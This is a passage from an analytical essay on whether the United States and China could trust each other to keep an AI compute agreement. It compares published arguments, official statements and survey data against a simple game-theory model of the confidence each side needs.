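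Their historical evidence is mixed. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which they do not discuss, is stronger evidence than their general claim about Soviet cheating. But the Soviet Union also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections. (The United States and NATO later concluded that Russia had broken that treaty by developing a banned cruise missile.) Their other example, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, concerns response more than detection because, as they say, other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act.

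Dodge and Hochberg's point that China is behind also suggests a reason for China not to cheat. A country that benefits from a general slowdown would lose that benefit if its cheating ended the slowdown. Whether it would still cheat depends on its chance of being caught, and so on whether verification is almost impossible, as they claim. Limits on the use of AI models would be very hard to verify, but most proposed compute agreements limit chips and large training runs instead. Dodge and Hochberg simply assert that inspections and ceilings cannot work for these either.

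In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Sheehan (2026) agrees that binding agreements are "probably not possible right now". He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems because it thinks this is in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two governments would share methods for testing for dangerous capabilities and tell each other what safeguards they use.

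In the model's terms, Sheehan is looking for steps on which both states are unconditional compliers, so each would comply even if it expected the other to cheat. He considers trust between the two countries unrealistic and, for this purpose, unnecessary. Talks would still change what each expects. Without information, he argues, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is neglecting safety to race ahead. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance at face value, but a long technical conversation would show whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, which is evidence of competence and only indirectly of intentions.

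Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a possible bonus, but his approach might make one harder to reach, because safer AI also makes a lead more tempting. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The payoffs assumed earlier were for a race with a 60% risk of catastrophe, where an uncontested lead is worth 10, C is 7, P is 3 and S is 0. If "25% safer" means the risk falls by a quarter, to 45%, and the lead becomes worth 10.2, then T, the lead's value after allowing for that risk, rises from 4 to 5.6. The required confidence that the rival will cooperate rises from 50% to 68%. This is no reason to refuse the technique, since it would make a race less dangerous.

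### What Chinese sources say about the United States

Chinese officials present China as the more willing partner. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was ready to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue and other channels (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). He also called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. At Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg would expect the same statements from a country that planned to cheat, so the statements can't settle the disagreement.

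Chinese complaints about the United States mostly concern exclusion. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, about an AI supply-chain agreement that Washington had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles". 曾 (2026) reported the exchange in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* for the state-run China News Service. The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

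American officials can describe the chip controls as protection against a rival they don't trust. To Beijing, the same controls look like an attempt to secure a lasting lead, which is what a state with T above C would want. The controls came three days before a summit at which the two presidents praised each other, so Chinese officials had to decide whether the praise or the controls were better evidence of American intentions.

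Some of the existing confidence seems to depend on particular people. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told The Straits Times in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that "Trump is Xi's best option", because others in the administration were driving the new controls. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He has two years left in office, and a compute agreement would have to last longer than that. Chinese officials who trust Trump have no reason to trust his successor as much.

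Washington and Beijing already disagree about whether they are keeping their trade truce. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, as it promised under the truce. Beijing has extended its suspension of some export restrictions until January 2027, and accuses Washington of double standards for criticising Chinese rules while imposing its own export controls. A promise to ease supplies is vague enough that each government can believe its own account. A numerical limit on chips would be harder to dispute, provided that both sides could count them.

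Beijing does not say in any of these statements whether it thinks Washington would keep to a limit on AI. Governments also make official statements partly for effect, so these may differ from what Chinese leaders tell each other.

### Is there a number to compare with the required confidence?

Of these sources, Dodge and Hochberg come closest to giving a probability. They write that the chance of a treaty actually limiting advanced AI work in autocratic countries is "essentially zero", but they give no calculation. According to the article's closing note, an AI model largely wrote the part containing this phrase from a conversation with one of the two authors, who then edited it.

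Taken literally, it would rule out almost any agreement. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, a state that was only 1% confident that its rival would comply should itself comply only if it had at least a 98.5% chance of detecting and answering a breach in time. But some governments that would cheat on an unverified promise would comply if they expected inspections to catch them, so a judgement about China's compliance means little unless it specifies the agreement's terms.

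Sheehan's "probably not possible" is about whether the two countries could reach an agreement, not whether they would keep it. They might be very unlikely to sign a strict agreement but quite likely to comply if they did, because only governments that meant to comply would accept the inspections.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 27% trusted China to do so. These are shares of people who trust each country to regulate well, not estimates of the chance that it would keep a treaty.

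A usable survey would have to describe a particular agreement, including its limits and inspections, and ask officials or experts how likely the other government would be to secretly exceed the limits within a stated period. It would have to cover both countries, because an agreement fails if either side is too doubtful. The answers would still need to be compared with the confidence each side needs to comply, which depends on assumed payoffs.
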